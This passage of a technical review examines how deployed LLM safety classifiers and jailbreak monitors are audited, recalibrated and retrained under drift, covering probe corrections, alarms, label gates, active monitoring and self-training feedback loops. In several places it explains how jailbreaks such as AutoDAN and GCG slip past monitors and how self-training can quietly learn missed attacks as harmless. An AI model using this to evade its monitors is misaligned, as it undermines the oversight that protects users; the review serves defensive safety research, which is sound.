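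### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu give the most detailed version of this view in a method they call Regime-Conditional Verification. It starts with a ready-made safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, which labels each pair of prompt and reply "safe" or "unsafe". The company deploying it has its own written policy, which may differ from what the classifier learned. A judge applies the policy to past exchanges, and adherence is the share of the classifier's verdicts that match the judge's. The judge could be human, but these experiments used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano.

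The two probes described in the first section, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, learn from the judge's labels to predict when the classifier is wrong. A calibration step turns each probe's score into a probability that the verdict is correct, and the system reverses the verdict if that probability is below 0.5.

The reason for having two probes is that a "safe" verdict can only be wrong by missing harm, and an "unsafe" one only by blocking something innocent. Suppose a single probe gives a group of exchanges the same score. Let w be the share of them with "safe" verdicts, and let q_s and q_u be the proportions of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. The best single probability for the whole group is

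m = w × q_s + (1 − w) × q_u

If 90 per cent of the verdicts are "safe", and 95 per cent of the "safe" verdicts but only 40 per cent of the "unsafe" ones are correct, then m is 0.895. The system would keep every verdict, although it should reverse the "unsafe" ones.

Separate probes did better than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons. When both versions used shared calibration, the average gain was 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the classifier and dataset. Adding a separate calibration for each verdict then changed adherence by less than 0.03 points, so the flaw in the formula was not the main problem. The shared probe seems to do worse mainly because it has only one set of weights, while different features indicate a missed attack and a wrongly blocked question.

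The table shows the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the judge, and the percentage that agreed with the datasets' human labels, before and after the probes corrected the verdicts.

| Dataset and classifier | Judge, before | Judge, after | Humans, before | Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 92.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
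| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7 | 92.0 | 81.3 | 91.6 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2 | 94.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 93.8 |

Measured against the judge's labels, every classifier improved, and the probes caught between 29 and 81 per cent of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had passed. However, two of the six classifiers got worse when measured against human labels. WildGuard lost three points on WildGuardMix, although its starting score was inflated because it had trained on many of the same items. The judge agrees with the human labels on that dataset only 93 per cent of the time, and the corrections moved the classifier closer to the judge. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the company trusts the judge's reading of the policy or the human labellers' reading.

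### The alarm, the audit and the gate

The same probes also determine when the system looks for an update. For each kind of verdict, the system counts how often the estimated probability that the verdict is correct falls below 0.5, and how often it falls below 0.95. It needs no labels to do this, and it raises an alarm when one of these counts runs above its usual rate for long enough.

Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard with simulated drift. They kept ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, out of the probes' training data and then mixed one category at a time into other traffic. The new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30 per cent over 19,000 exchanges. They ran each category with ten random seeds, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5 per cent. By then roughly 7,300 exchanges had arrived since the drift began, about 420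 of them from the new category.

The new alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no campaign. A simpler alarm, which compares the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones, also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4 per cent and with no false alarms. So the new alarm detects campaigns somewhat earlier but is less reliable. Sandoval and Topcu point out that any alarm could start the steps that follow, and those steps matter more to the argument for outside checks.

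After an alarm, the judge labels 300 exchanges from the current traffic mix, and the system uses them to retrain and recalibrate the probes. The judge labels another 300 for the gate, and the system never trains on these. The new probes go live if their true positive rate has fallen by at most 5 percentage points from its level before the drift and their false positive rate has risen by at most 5 points. If they fail, the judge adds 300 labels to the training set, up to a total of 1,200, and the system tries again. After four failed attempts, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself. One episode can require up to 1,500 labels, including the 300 for the gate.

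Of 100 episodes, 79 ended with probes that passed the gate, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. When the audits could keep growing until the data ran out, at between about 1,800 and 3,700 labels, 87 passed. More labels generally made little difference, and the median change in the true positive rate between the first 300 labels and the last was zero. This fits the earlier point that a probe can only reweigh features the frozen network already computes.

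Sandoval and Topcu describe the 79 episodes as repaired, but the updated probes had a higher true positive rate than the old ones in only 44 of them. The rate was unchanged in 27 and fell in eight, and the median change was a gain of 1.4 points. Before retraining, the old probes in these episodes had a median true positive rate of 79.2 per cent. The pass mark for one of the other episodes was 76.05 per cent. If the marks elsewhere were similar, many of the old probes would have passed without an update. The count of 79 may therefore reflect how little damage the drift did as much as how well the repairs worked.

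### How much a small gate can measure

A test on 300 exchanges is imprecise because few of them are harmful. One gate contained 47 harmful exchanges, so each one changed the catch rate by about 2.1 percentage points, and a candidate had to catch 36 to reach the 76.05 per cent pass mark. A candidate that catches 78 per cent in the long run would fail this gate about a third of the time, while one that catches 70 per cent, and should fail, would pass about a fifth of the time.

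Sandoval and Topcu tested their last resort, fine-tuning the classifier, in only one episode, which involved disinformation. Thirteen successive audits had used 3,720 labels without producing probes that could pass. Sandoval and Topcu then fine-tuned Llama Guard on 480 of the labelled exchanges, which took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The classifier's own true positive rate rose by 6.3 points, but its false positive rate exceeded the limit in four of five runs. Adding refitted probes fixed this, and the combination passed a larger test of 2,820 exchanges all five times. But the original classifier also passed that larger test without probes. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the failure that led to the fine-tuning came from the small gate, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was needed.

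Small losses can also accumulate over repeated updates, because after each accepted repair the new probes' score on the gate becomes the standard for the next round. Each round may lose up to 5 points, so four rounds could in principle take the true positive rate from 81 to 61 per cent without failing a test. An operator could prevent this by keeping the original standard, or by also comparing every candidate with a frozen reference.

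In five longer runs, one campaign followed another on the same deployment. The system made between zero and four accepted repairs in each run before it stopped. After every repair it treated the new mix of traffic as normal, and by the end of the longest run more than half of that "normal" traffic was attack material. Two of the runs stopped because the next campaign set off no alarm. Audits happened only after alarms, so there were no labels to show how much harm was getting through. A gate can only reject bad updates, so it doesn't help when a monitor fails to propose any update. This is a good reason to audit on a fixed schedule as well as after alarms.

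Sangfor's gate, described in the first section, tests each threat separately, whereas Sandoval and Topcu test on one mixed sample. With a mixed sample, a candidate could handle the new category badly and still pass by doing well on everything else. But Sangfor combines both kinds of error into one F1 score, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. An operator could fairly easily combine Sangfor's separate threat tests with Sandoval and Topcu's separate error measures, though this would need more labels.

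### A detector that tests what a prompt does

Audit labels usually come from a person or model that examines the text. Piet and colleagues pair their self-trained detector with a second one that instead tries out suspicious prompts, a method they call active monitoring. The second detector needs no training, so the self-trained detector's mistakes can't affect it.

First, a moderation tool checks the chatbot's reply, and only prompts that produced a harmful reply go further. A language model then separates the prompt into the exploit and the harmful request, which it does correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Finally, the system combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

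Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful replies avoids a common mistake. The test model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the old one, for instance when the original prompt is a long story written for a single purpose. All ten replies are then harmful in the same way, so they count as only one kind of harm.

The team considered using the self-trained detector instead of the moderation tool to choose which prompts to examine, but decided against it because active monitoring would then never cover the attacks the detector missed. Likewise, in any audit, reviewers who see only what the monitor flags can correct its false alarms but will not find its misses.

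At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, active monitoring caught 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies and 81.5 per cent of all attempts, including failed ones. Both figures are below the self-trained detector's 99.8 per cent. (The paper's introduction misprints the 95.9 per cent true positive rate as 4.1 per cent, which is the miss rate.)

The order reversed on two kinds of attack absent from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG, which both use software to search for text that overcomes a model's safety training. Active monitoring caught 51 per cent of successful AutoDAN attacks, and the self-trained detector caught 10 per cent. For successful GCG attacks, the figures were 79 and 14 per cent. Most of active monitoring's failures occurred because part of the prompt was nonsense and the system could not separate the exploit from its request.

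This is the best direct evidence in the jailbreak literature for using a signal from outside the loop. More self-training would probably reinforce the self-trained detector's misses on these attacks, while labels from active monitoring could correct many of them. On the ordinary dataset, where the self-trained detector had little room to improve, adding the second detector's verdicts raised the true positive rate only from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent and also raised the false positive rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent.

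Active monitoring misses exploits that work with only one request, and it would miss any that succeed against the deployed chatbot but not against the test model. It also produces enough false alarms that Piet and colleagues doubt it should retrain a classifier automatically. They suggest using it to show possible new attacks to human analysts, who could then add examples to the training set.

### Updating on chosen examples without a gate

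Some methods use outside labels to make an update but not to approve it. DriftGuard, Xin and colleagues' system for moderating comments, retrains when any of several measures crosses a threshold. These include changes in the overall text, abuse aimed at identity groups, the model's uncertainty, and the amount of toxicity it predicts or misses. Measuring missed toxicity requires correct labels. The experiments had them for every comment, but a live service would have to rely on delayed reviews or weaker signals.

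In a test on comments from a later period, the measure of overall text change was 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking an identity group had risen by 3.3 percentage points and the rate of missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, and both increases triggered an update. Retraining on 800 selected comments raised the true positive rate from 84.5 to 87.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent after retraining on 800 comments chosen at random in equal numbers from each class.

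However, the comparison with random selection is hard to trust. The published figures for random selection imply that a third of the test comments were toxic, while those for the other two methods imply half, although all three supposedly used the same test set. The improvement over no update doesn't have this problem.

A second test applied a model trained on one collection of comments to another that people had written to fool classifiers. The update raised the true positive rate from 71.1 to 85.2 per cent. But the accuracy and miss figures imply that the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments flagged, also rose from about 63 to 71 per cent. Neither version would be usable on a real site. Sandoval and Topcu's 5-point limit on extra false alarms would have ruled out this update, whereas Xin and colleagues describe no test that could have stopped it. Correct training labels don't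 guarantee a good update, particularly when the method selects the hardest examples.

### Moving only the threshold

A much lighter option is to leave the monitor alone and use audit labels to reset its threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe two ways of choosing one that limit the false positive rate. For the simpler one, suppose an operator has n harmless examples and a given threshold flags k of them. The threshold is acceptable for a target rate ε if

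(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 harmless examples and a target of 1 per cent, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. This keeps the false-positive rate within the target on average, but a particular batch of examples may give a threshold whose rate exceeds it. The other method requires a stated level of confidence that the rate is within the target, which takes more examples. The table shows the fewest examples with which a threshold can qualify, assuming the threshold flags none of them.

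| Target false positive rate | Examples needed on average | Examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Even the smaller requirements can be a problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of probes that monitor AI agents, had only 23 usable harmless cases in one setting, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10 per cent target. Another setting had enough, but a threshold chosen for 10 per cent flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7 per cent. If the test cases had resembled the earlier ones, the chance of a result that bad would have been about 1 in 570. The guarantees hold only while new traffic resembles the labelled examples, and Schirmer and colleagues don't test what happens when it doesn't.

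Controlling false alarms also gives no guarantee about how many attacks get through, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out. A threshold can be perfectly calibrated on harmless prompts while a new exploit scores below it every time. Schirmer and colleagues found that the quality of the scores mattered most. A detector trained for one dataset caught nearly all of that dataset's harmful replies, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80 per cent of the harmful conversations in another.

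The simplest way to adjust a monitor's threshold without labels is to keep the share of flagged traffic constant, but this can hide a rise in harmful prompts. Suppose a monitor always flags the 200 highest-scoring prompts out of 10,000. If the number of harmful prompts rises from 200 to 1,000, the monitor misses at least 80 per cent of them while its alarm rate stays the same. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) finds that monitors which tune themselves to a fixed alarm rate adjust to slow faults instead of revealing them, and *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes a similar effect in systems that retrieve documents.

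A more careful label-free method comes from Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. After an alarm, it keeps the old labelled examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. The weight of an example x should be

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where the two terms are how common such an example is in the new and old traffic. A small additional classifier estimates this ratio by learning to tell new traffic from old, and the method keeps every weight between 0.1 and 10. The weighted examples then set a new threshold, which should make the safety classifier's answers include the correct label 90 per cent of the time. An answer may contain both labels, in which case the system abstains.

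For three of the four safety classifiers that Leong tested, the additional classifier separated old traffic from new perfectly. No old example looked like the new traffic to it, so the method gave them all the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the threshold hardly moved. When the harmful prompts were paraphrased, the share of Llama Guard's answers that included the correct label fell by 71.5 points, and the method recovered only 1.5 of those points.

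Compressing the classifier's internal features to 32 numbers made old and new traffic harder to separate. On a set of real jailbreaks, this raised the share of Llama Guard's answers that included the correct label from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent. But Leong did not measure how often the system abstained by giving both labels, and a system that always did so would score 100 per cent. The old examples in the test were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't provide information about a kind of attack that none of them contains, so it can't replace an audit.

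### Labels, delay and the judge's mistakes

The main cost of a gate is its labels. To estimate a true positive rate of about 80 per cent to within 5 points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, an operator needs about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

harmful examples. At the 16 per cent share of harmful exchanges in the gate described above, a random sample would need nearly 1,600 labels to contain that many. At a base rate of 2 per cent, it would need about 12,300, and a random 300 would contain only six harmful prompts. The median of 600 labels per episode therefore owes a good deal to test data in which harm was common.

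Still, the number of labels needed depends on the precision an operator wants and on the base rate, and hardly at all on the amount of traffic. A large service could collect 12,300 labels for an occasional update much more easily than a small one. If a person takes a minute over each exchange, 600 labels take ten hours and 12,300 take about 205. A model can do the same work far faster, so most operators will probably want one to do most of the labeling.

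False alarms also create work, since each one can start an audit. Leong found that one alarm went off by mistake in 4.3 per cent of ordinary streams, but in 23.4 per cent when the harmless traffic came from a wider range of sources, such as coding and creative writing. Leong suggested fixing this by recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic.

For some monitors, an outside check would add very little. In the main experiment of Piet and colleagues, the self-trained detector kept up with one trained on correct labels. Checking each of about 39 weekly updates with 300 labels would have taken 11,700 labels, half the number of prompts in the dataset, to approve updates that were already sound. The checks would mainly have guarded against a large failure, because 300 labels were too few to reveal the small losses that appeared when the team retrained only a classification head. An operator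 who doesn't know in advance whether drift will stay slow may reasonably want that protection anyway, perhaps testing monthly instead of weekly.

An outside check need not delay updates much. Sangfor's gated system responds to a new threat within a day, faster than the weekly self-training cycle. In the simulated campaigns, 420 exchanges arrived before the median alarm, which suggests that the alarm may be the slower part of the response. But waiting for the check leaves the old monitor in place, which is a drawback if the old monitor is failing and the update is good.

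The judge's mistakes are harder to handle because they affect both the training labels and the test. Suppose a gate holds 47 harmful and 253 harmless exchanges, and the judge gets 5 per cent of each wrong. It will label about 58 exchanges "harmful", of which about 45 are harmful and 13 are harmless. A perfect monitor flags only the 45 of those 58, so its measured true positive rate is 78 per cent, while a monitor that has learned to repeat the judge's mistakes scores 100 per cent.

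Comparing each candidate's score with an earlier score from the same judge removes part of this error if the judge is wrong about equally often before and after the drift. A new attack may change how often the judge is wrong. If the same disguise gets past both the judge and the monitor, the audit will label the attack "harmless" and the gate will approve an update that ignores it. Active monitoring helps somewhat because it depends on what an exploit makes a model do, though it too needs a tool that recognises harmful replies. People could also recheck a sample of the judge's labels, including exchanges that both the judge and the monitor labelled harmless.

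## How rare harmful cases and missing labels change the result

The share of a monitor's self-labels that are wrong depends on the traffic as well as the monitor. A monitor whose labels are almost all correct in an experiment can be wrong about most of the prompts it labels "harmful" in a live service, simply because harmful prompts are rarer there.

Let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Of the prompts that the monitor labels "harmful", the share that really are harmful is

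bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this to a million prompts and a monitor with the same rates as the self-trained detector of Piet and colleagues, which caught 99.7 per cent of harmful prompts and flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

| Base rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | "Harmful" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900 in 23,550 (*JailbreaksOverTime*) | 165,108 | 834 | 99.5% |
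| 1 in 100 | 9,970 | 990 | 91.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 49.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

More than 99.8 per cent of labels are correct in every row, so the problem does not show up in overall accuracy. When the base rate falls to the false positive rate, about half the "harmful" labels are wrong. For 99.5 per cent of "harmful" labels to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the monitor could flag only one harmless prompt in 200,000.

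These figures are illustrative. The rates of 99.7 and 0.1 per cent come from a threshold that Piet and colleagues set for the evaluation, and the detector may have used a different threshold to assign its self-labels. One passage of their paper also describes retraining on "high-confidence predictions", which would make the labels more accurate.

### Two experiments with plenty of harm

The base rate in *JailbreaksOverTime* was set by design, since most of the jailbreaks come from a fixed draw of ten a day. Piet and colleagues write that harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in practice, and that privacy restrictions kept them from testing on providers' own traffic.

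Their data give only a rough guide to the natural rate of jailbreaks. They found 54 in the WildChat conversations, or about 1 in 365 prompts. At that rate, about 73 per cent of the "harmful" labels in the illustration would be right. The true rate in WildChat is probably higher, because the team read only prompts that had drawn a toxic reply from their test model, and other services may have quite different users.

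The effect of a thousand wrong labels in a million depends partly on how the operator trains the monitor. Many training methods give the two classes equal weight so that the monitor doesn't ignore the rare one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, each prompt labelled "harmful" then counts about 500 times as much as one labelled "harmless". The 999 false alarms make up 0.1 per cent of the data but carry 25 per cent of the training weight. With the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime*, false alarms would carry only 0.25 per cent of the weight.

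False alarms also tend to cluster around certain subjects, so correct labels on similar prompts may not outweigh them. For example, the moderation tool in Piet and colleagues' second detector sometimes flagged harmless text containing words such as "wound" or "abuse".

The result that Piet and colleagues measured still holds. True and false positive rates don't depend on the mix of cases in a test set, so 99.7 per cent would mean the same at any base rate. But the mix does affect training. Self-labels worked as well as correct labels in an experiment where the two were nearly identical, which doesn't show how well self-training works when half the "harmful" labels are wrong. It might still work, since the training data would still include the genuine jailbreaks that humans labelled in the first month.

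DroidEvolver's dataset had an even higher share of malware, about half. Xu and colleagues used 34,722 malicious apps and 33,294 harmless ones. The next table shows how much better a detector looks on such a mix, using a hypothetical detector that catches 95 per cent of malware and flags 5 per cent of harmless apps.

| Share of apps that are malware | "Malware" labels that are wrong | "Harmless" labels that are wrong | F1 |
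|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.6% | 79% |
| 1% | 84% | 0.05% | 28% |

The detector is the same in every row, yet its F1 falls from 95 to 28 per cent. Some of the gap between DroidEvolver's original score and its later ones could therefore come from the mix of apps alone. But a constant mix can't explain why its performance fell over time. Kan and colleagues also removed several biases at once, so their re-evaluation doesn't show how much the mix lowered the score.

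Harmful cases were common in both experiments, so the base rate also can't explain why self-training succeeded on jailbreaks and failed on Android malware. The quality of the first detector, discussed earlier, is a better explanation. But the arithmetic does show that neither experiment tested self-training under the conditions a chatbot's monitor would probably face.

### Feedback from one side only

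The calculation so far assumes that someone could find out which labels are wrong. In practice, a monitor's own decisions affect which cases people check, which researchers call the selective labels problem. When a monitor blocks a prompt, the chatbot never answers it, so nobody sees whether the answer would have been harmful. Reviewers rarely look at the prompts it passes. Users may complain when an innocent question is blocked, but someone whose jailbreak worked has no reason to report it.

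*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a simple version of this problem. A learner examines apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prisoner whom a model expects to reoffend. If the prediction keeps the prisoner in jail, nobody will learn whether it was right.

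For a monitor, tasting an apple corresponds to flagging a prompt and having a reviewer check it. A false alarm costs the reviewer some time but produces a correct label, while a missed jailbreak produces no label at all. The learner can reduce this problem by sometimes flagging prompts that it believes are harmless. Suppose that, if it always saw the right answer, it would make at most A false alarms and M misses before it had learned the rule. With feedback only on flagged prompts, it flags a random fraction p of those it would otherwise pass. Over N prompts this adds at most pN false alarms. It also takes an average of 1/p misses before a reviewer sees one, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

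A + pN + M/p

This is smallest when p = √(M/N), which gives A + 2√(MN), the same bound Long and colleagues proved. If A and M are both 10 and N is a million, a learner with full feedback makes at most 20 mistakes. With one-sided feedback the bound is about 6,335, and to achieve it the learner has to send about one in 316 apparently harmless prompts to a reviewer.

Raman and colleagues analyse an example close to the case of a rare exploit. Exactly one prompt in an endless list is harmful, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback it makes one mistake, because the first miss reveals the harmful prompt. With one-sided feedback, their theorem implies that the best possible learner facing the worst possible sequence would be expected to make between 125 and 2,001 mistakes over a million prompts. If instead every prompt except one is harmful, the learner can flag everything until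 a reviewer points out the exception, so it makes only one mistake even with one-sided feedback. One-sided feedback therefore leads to many more mistakes when harm is rare.

A learner can also explore without random checks. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a learner that chooses by a fixed rule, and its worst-case number of mistakes grows only slightly faster than √N. In cases like the single harmful prompt, a learner must still check some prompts that look harmless, because it never receives the label for a prompt it always passes.

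These results assume that a reviewer checks every flagged prompt and is always right. Pure self-training provides less information because nobody checks even the flagged prompts.

### When a mistake becomes the record

The problem is more serious in hospitals, because a prediction can change what happens to a patient. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that doctors who act on an imperfect model alter the data used to train later models. A model might wrongly predict that a patient in intensive care will die. If the doctors then switch to palliative care and the patient dies, the prediction will look correct in the hospital's records.

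Two years later, the same team simulated repeated updates in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their main dataset had about 31,000 samples from intensive care. They trained a model to predict death within 48 hours, retrained it on each year's data, and then applied it to the next year's patients. They assumed the worst case, in which every false positive changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. A self-training monitor fits that assumption exactly, because each false alarm becomes a training example labelled "harmful".

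The simulated models became less accurate over the years, but the corrupted records could make them appear stable or improving. False positive rates in the simulations reached 20 per cent or more, far above the jailbreak detector's 0.1 per cent, so the simulations are better evidence about which precautions help than about how fast a monitor would lose accuracy.

One precaution is to correct a random share of the mistakes. The team compared two models that started with about the same number of wrong labels at the first update. The first had a false positive rate of 20 per cent, but a random half of its errors were kept out of the record. The second had a stricter threshold, which lowered its rate to 10 per cent. The first model held up considerably better. A stricter threshold removes only the mistakes closest to it and leaves the confident ones, while random correction removes some of both.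 For a monitor, this suggests that checking a random half of the flagged prompts would help more than halving the false positive rate by raising the threshold, although it would need far more human work.

Keeping the original data also helped, as it did for the malware detector ADAPT. How often the model updated made no significant difference when the training set kept growing. But when each update dropped the oldest data, frequent updates did much more damage than infrequent ones once the original records had gone.

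Simpler models and stronger regularisation also reduced the damage. At a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the performance of logistic regression declined much less than that of deeper networks, which were better able to memorise the wrong labels. At 10 per cent, model size made no clear difference.

The wrong labels were hard to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried dropping samples on which the model had low confidence, and two methods that estimate whether each sample helps or harms the model. On income data, all three methods detected randomly flipped labels better than chance, but they were worse at detecting labels that the model itself had corrupted. On credit data, none of them beat chance at detecting corrupted labels. This is to be expected, because the corrupted labels agree with what the model has already learned.

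The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to discard every sample that the model had predicted as positive. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) likewise suggests that removing potentially confounded outcomes may help when a hospital retrains a model it already uses. The hospital data still contained some positive examples after this step, because some patients died whom the model had predicted would live. A monitor that relies on self-labels has no such examples. If it discarded everything it had labelled "harmful", only "harmless" labels would remain, and it would learn nothing about new attacks.

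Adam and colleagues also propose recording doctors' opinions about a random sample of patients before and immediately after the doctors see the prediction, to measure how much it influences them. Reviewers of a monitor's decisions could likewise label each prompt before they learn the monitor's verdict. Otherwise their labels may repeat some of the monitor's mistakes.

A correct prediction can also corrupt the data. Suppose an operator labels a prompt harmful only if it led to a harmful reply. In the first week the monitor blocks an exploit, so there are no harmful replies and the exploit looks safe. The retrained monitor lets it through in the second week, the harmful replies return, and the next update blocks it again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) found that repeated updates of this kind can settle into an oscillation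 between two values, or into a state in which the model predicts its own effect. It also shows that performance can worsen even while the method for fitting the model improves.

Chatbot operators have an advantage over hospitals here, because they can give a blocked prompt to a model in a closed test and read the reply. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring does something similar with a small test model. Such testing recovers much of the missing evidence about blocked prompts, but running it on all the traffic that the monitor passes would be expensive.

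Changing how the monitor turns scores into labels may also limit the feedback. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that models whose outputs enter their own future training data are more stable if they stay well calibrated, which is more often the case when they sample their outputs. Suppose a monitor gives 100 similar prompts a score of 0.3, and 30 of them are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all 100 "harmless", and retraining pushes their scores towards 0. If it instead labels each prompt "harmful" with a probability of 0.3, about 30 get that label, and the average score of all 100 should stay near 0.3. Many of the labels are still wrong, and the method adds no new information about the prompts. It also depends on calibration, which often gets worse under drift.

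### Labels that arrive late

Even when correct labels arrive, they may describe traffic that has already changed. *DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) gives the example of patients recovering from surgery. Doctors collect measurements every day, but may not know for weeks whether a patient has recovered or developed complications. A model that waits for those labels trains on measurements that are several weeks old.

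In one of Wang and You's illustrations, conditions change at step 5,000 and labels arrive 500 steps late, so every new label until step 5,500 describes the old conditions. They call this period the "blind adaptation zone" because the model keeps updating from labels that no longer match its current inputs.

Wang and You's method keeps two learners. The main one trains only on correct labels, however late they arrive. A temporary one trains on estimated labels for recent cases, so it can adapt sooner. To make the estimates, the method links each case to its nearest neighbour in a denser region of the data and passes labels along these links. The estimates can be fractional, such as 0.7 instead of 1, to reflect uncertainty. They report that the combination outperforms existing methods, especially under drift.

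The separation would be useful for a monitor. If a new exploit appears and reviewers take two weeks to confirm it, a monitor that retrains weekly on its own labels may already have trained on hundreds of copies labelled "harmless". A few late corrections would have to outweigh all of those copies, unless the operator also relabelled the stored ones. The main learner in *DT-GOL* would never have trained on those wrong labels. The temporary learner could still mislabel the copies, because an exploit that closely resembles ordinary traffic would get its label from that traffic.

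Wang and You assume that every correct label eventually arrives. But a monitor never receives most of its labels, a case that Gomes and colleagues treat as an infinite delay. They noted in 2021 that researchers had done little work on streams in which some labels arrive late and others never arrive. The delay is also likely to differ between false alarms and missed attacks. A blocked user may complain within minutes, while the operator may learn of a missed jailbreak only after someone investigates the harm it caused. If the operator treats prompts as harmless until somebody reports them, the most recent traffic will always look safer than it is.

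Some of the wrong labels may also be deliberate, since a chatbot's users can influence its monitor's training data.

### A test at realistic base rates

Repeating the comparison between self-labels, correct labels and no retraining at several base rates, such as 16, 1 and 0.1 per cent, could settle much of this. Only the retraining traffic needs a realistic mix. The test set can contain many jailbreaks, because their share of it doesn't affect true and false positive rates.

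Building the training traffic is the hard part. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the 19,650 harmless prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* would allow about 20 jailbreaks over the whole ten months. Most exploits would appear once or not at all, so a poor result might come from too few examples rather than wrong labels. Keeping all 3,900 jailbreaks would require about 3.9 million harmless prompts. Researchers couldn't take these from unchecked chat logs, because at least 1 in 365 WildChat prompts is a jailbreak, which is already above the target rate.

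A live service already has realistic traffic, but it needs random audits to find wrong self-labels. Checking the flagged prompts takes little work, because if about half of the "harmful" labels are right, reviewers can estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points from a random sample of 300. Missed attacks are much harder to measure. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen passed prompts and find no harmful ones before they could be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses less than a tenth of all attacks. To confirm a miss rate as low as 0.3 per cent, they would have to check about a million.

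Reviewers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from prompts that scored just below the threshold, provided they record each prompt's probability of selection and correct for it in the estimate. They still need to sample some of the lowest-scoring prompts, because these would include any exploit that the monitor doesn't recognise at all. If self-training performed as well as training on correct labels at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and the audits found no large group of missed attacks, rare harm would no longer be a strong objection to self-training. If the self-trained monitor began to flag more harmless prompts, or performed worse than one that never retrained, the success on *JailbreaksOverTime* would have depended on that dataset's unusually high share of jailbreaks.

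## Whether a monitor can tell that it has gone wrong

Random audits can find the attacks that a monitor misses, but they take tens of thousands of labels when attacks are rare. Recognising a failing monitor from numbers it already produces would take much less labelling. Several of these numbers can be useful warning signs for a monitor that never changes, but self-training can make all of them look normal while the monitor gets worse.

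### Warning signs that need no labels

The simplest sign of whether a monitor has gone wrong is its confidence. If a monitor is well calibrated, its average confidence over a week of traffic estimates its accuracy. But in the earlier example of the probe that trained on its own verdicts, average confidence rose from 55 to 83 per cent over three weeks, while the share of correct verdicts fell from half to none. An operator watching only confidence would have thought the monitor was improving. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) notes that TENT, a well-known entropy minimisation method used on image models, also tends to lower a model's uncertainty over time. An alarm with a fixed uncertainty threshold therefore becomes less sensitive the longer the model adapts.

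Disagreement among several monitors, or between this week's monitor and last week's, is another sign that a monitor has gone wrong. But a self-trained monitor learns to reproduce last week's verdicts, so the two versions will usually agree. Ensemble members that train on a shared vote also grow more alike.

The operator can also measure how far new traffic lies from the training data, as Sangfor does with the ten nearest training examples. An unfamiliar exploit may stand out at first. But if the first week's copies then join the training set, ten of them are enough to bring the next copy's distance close to zero, even if all ten are labeled "harmless", so the warning disappears after one update. Measuring distance from the original training data would preserve the warning, but it would also produce more and more warnings about new kinds of harmless traffic.

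*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that measures based on confidence or disagreement rely on correlations that don't always hold, so they can't guarantee anything about accuracy.

### Betting against the data

Whichever sign operators watch, they have to decide how large a change justifies an alarm. If a test run daily has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 60 days is about 95 per cent. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains one family of these tests as a betting game.

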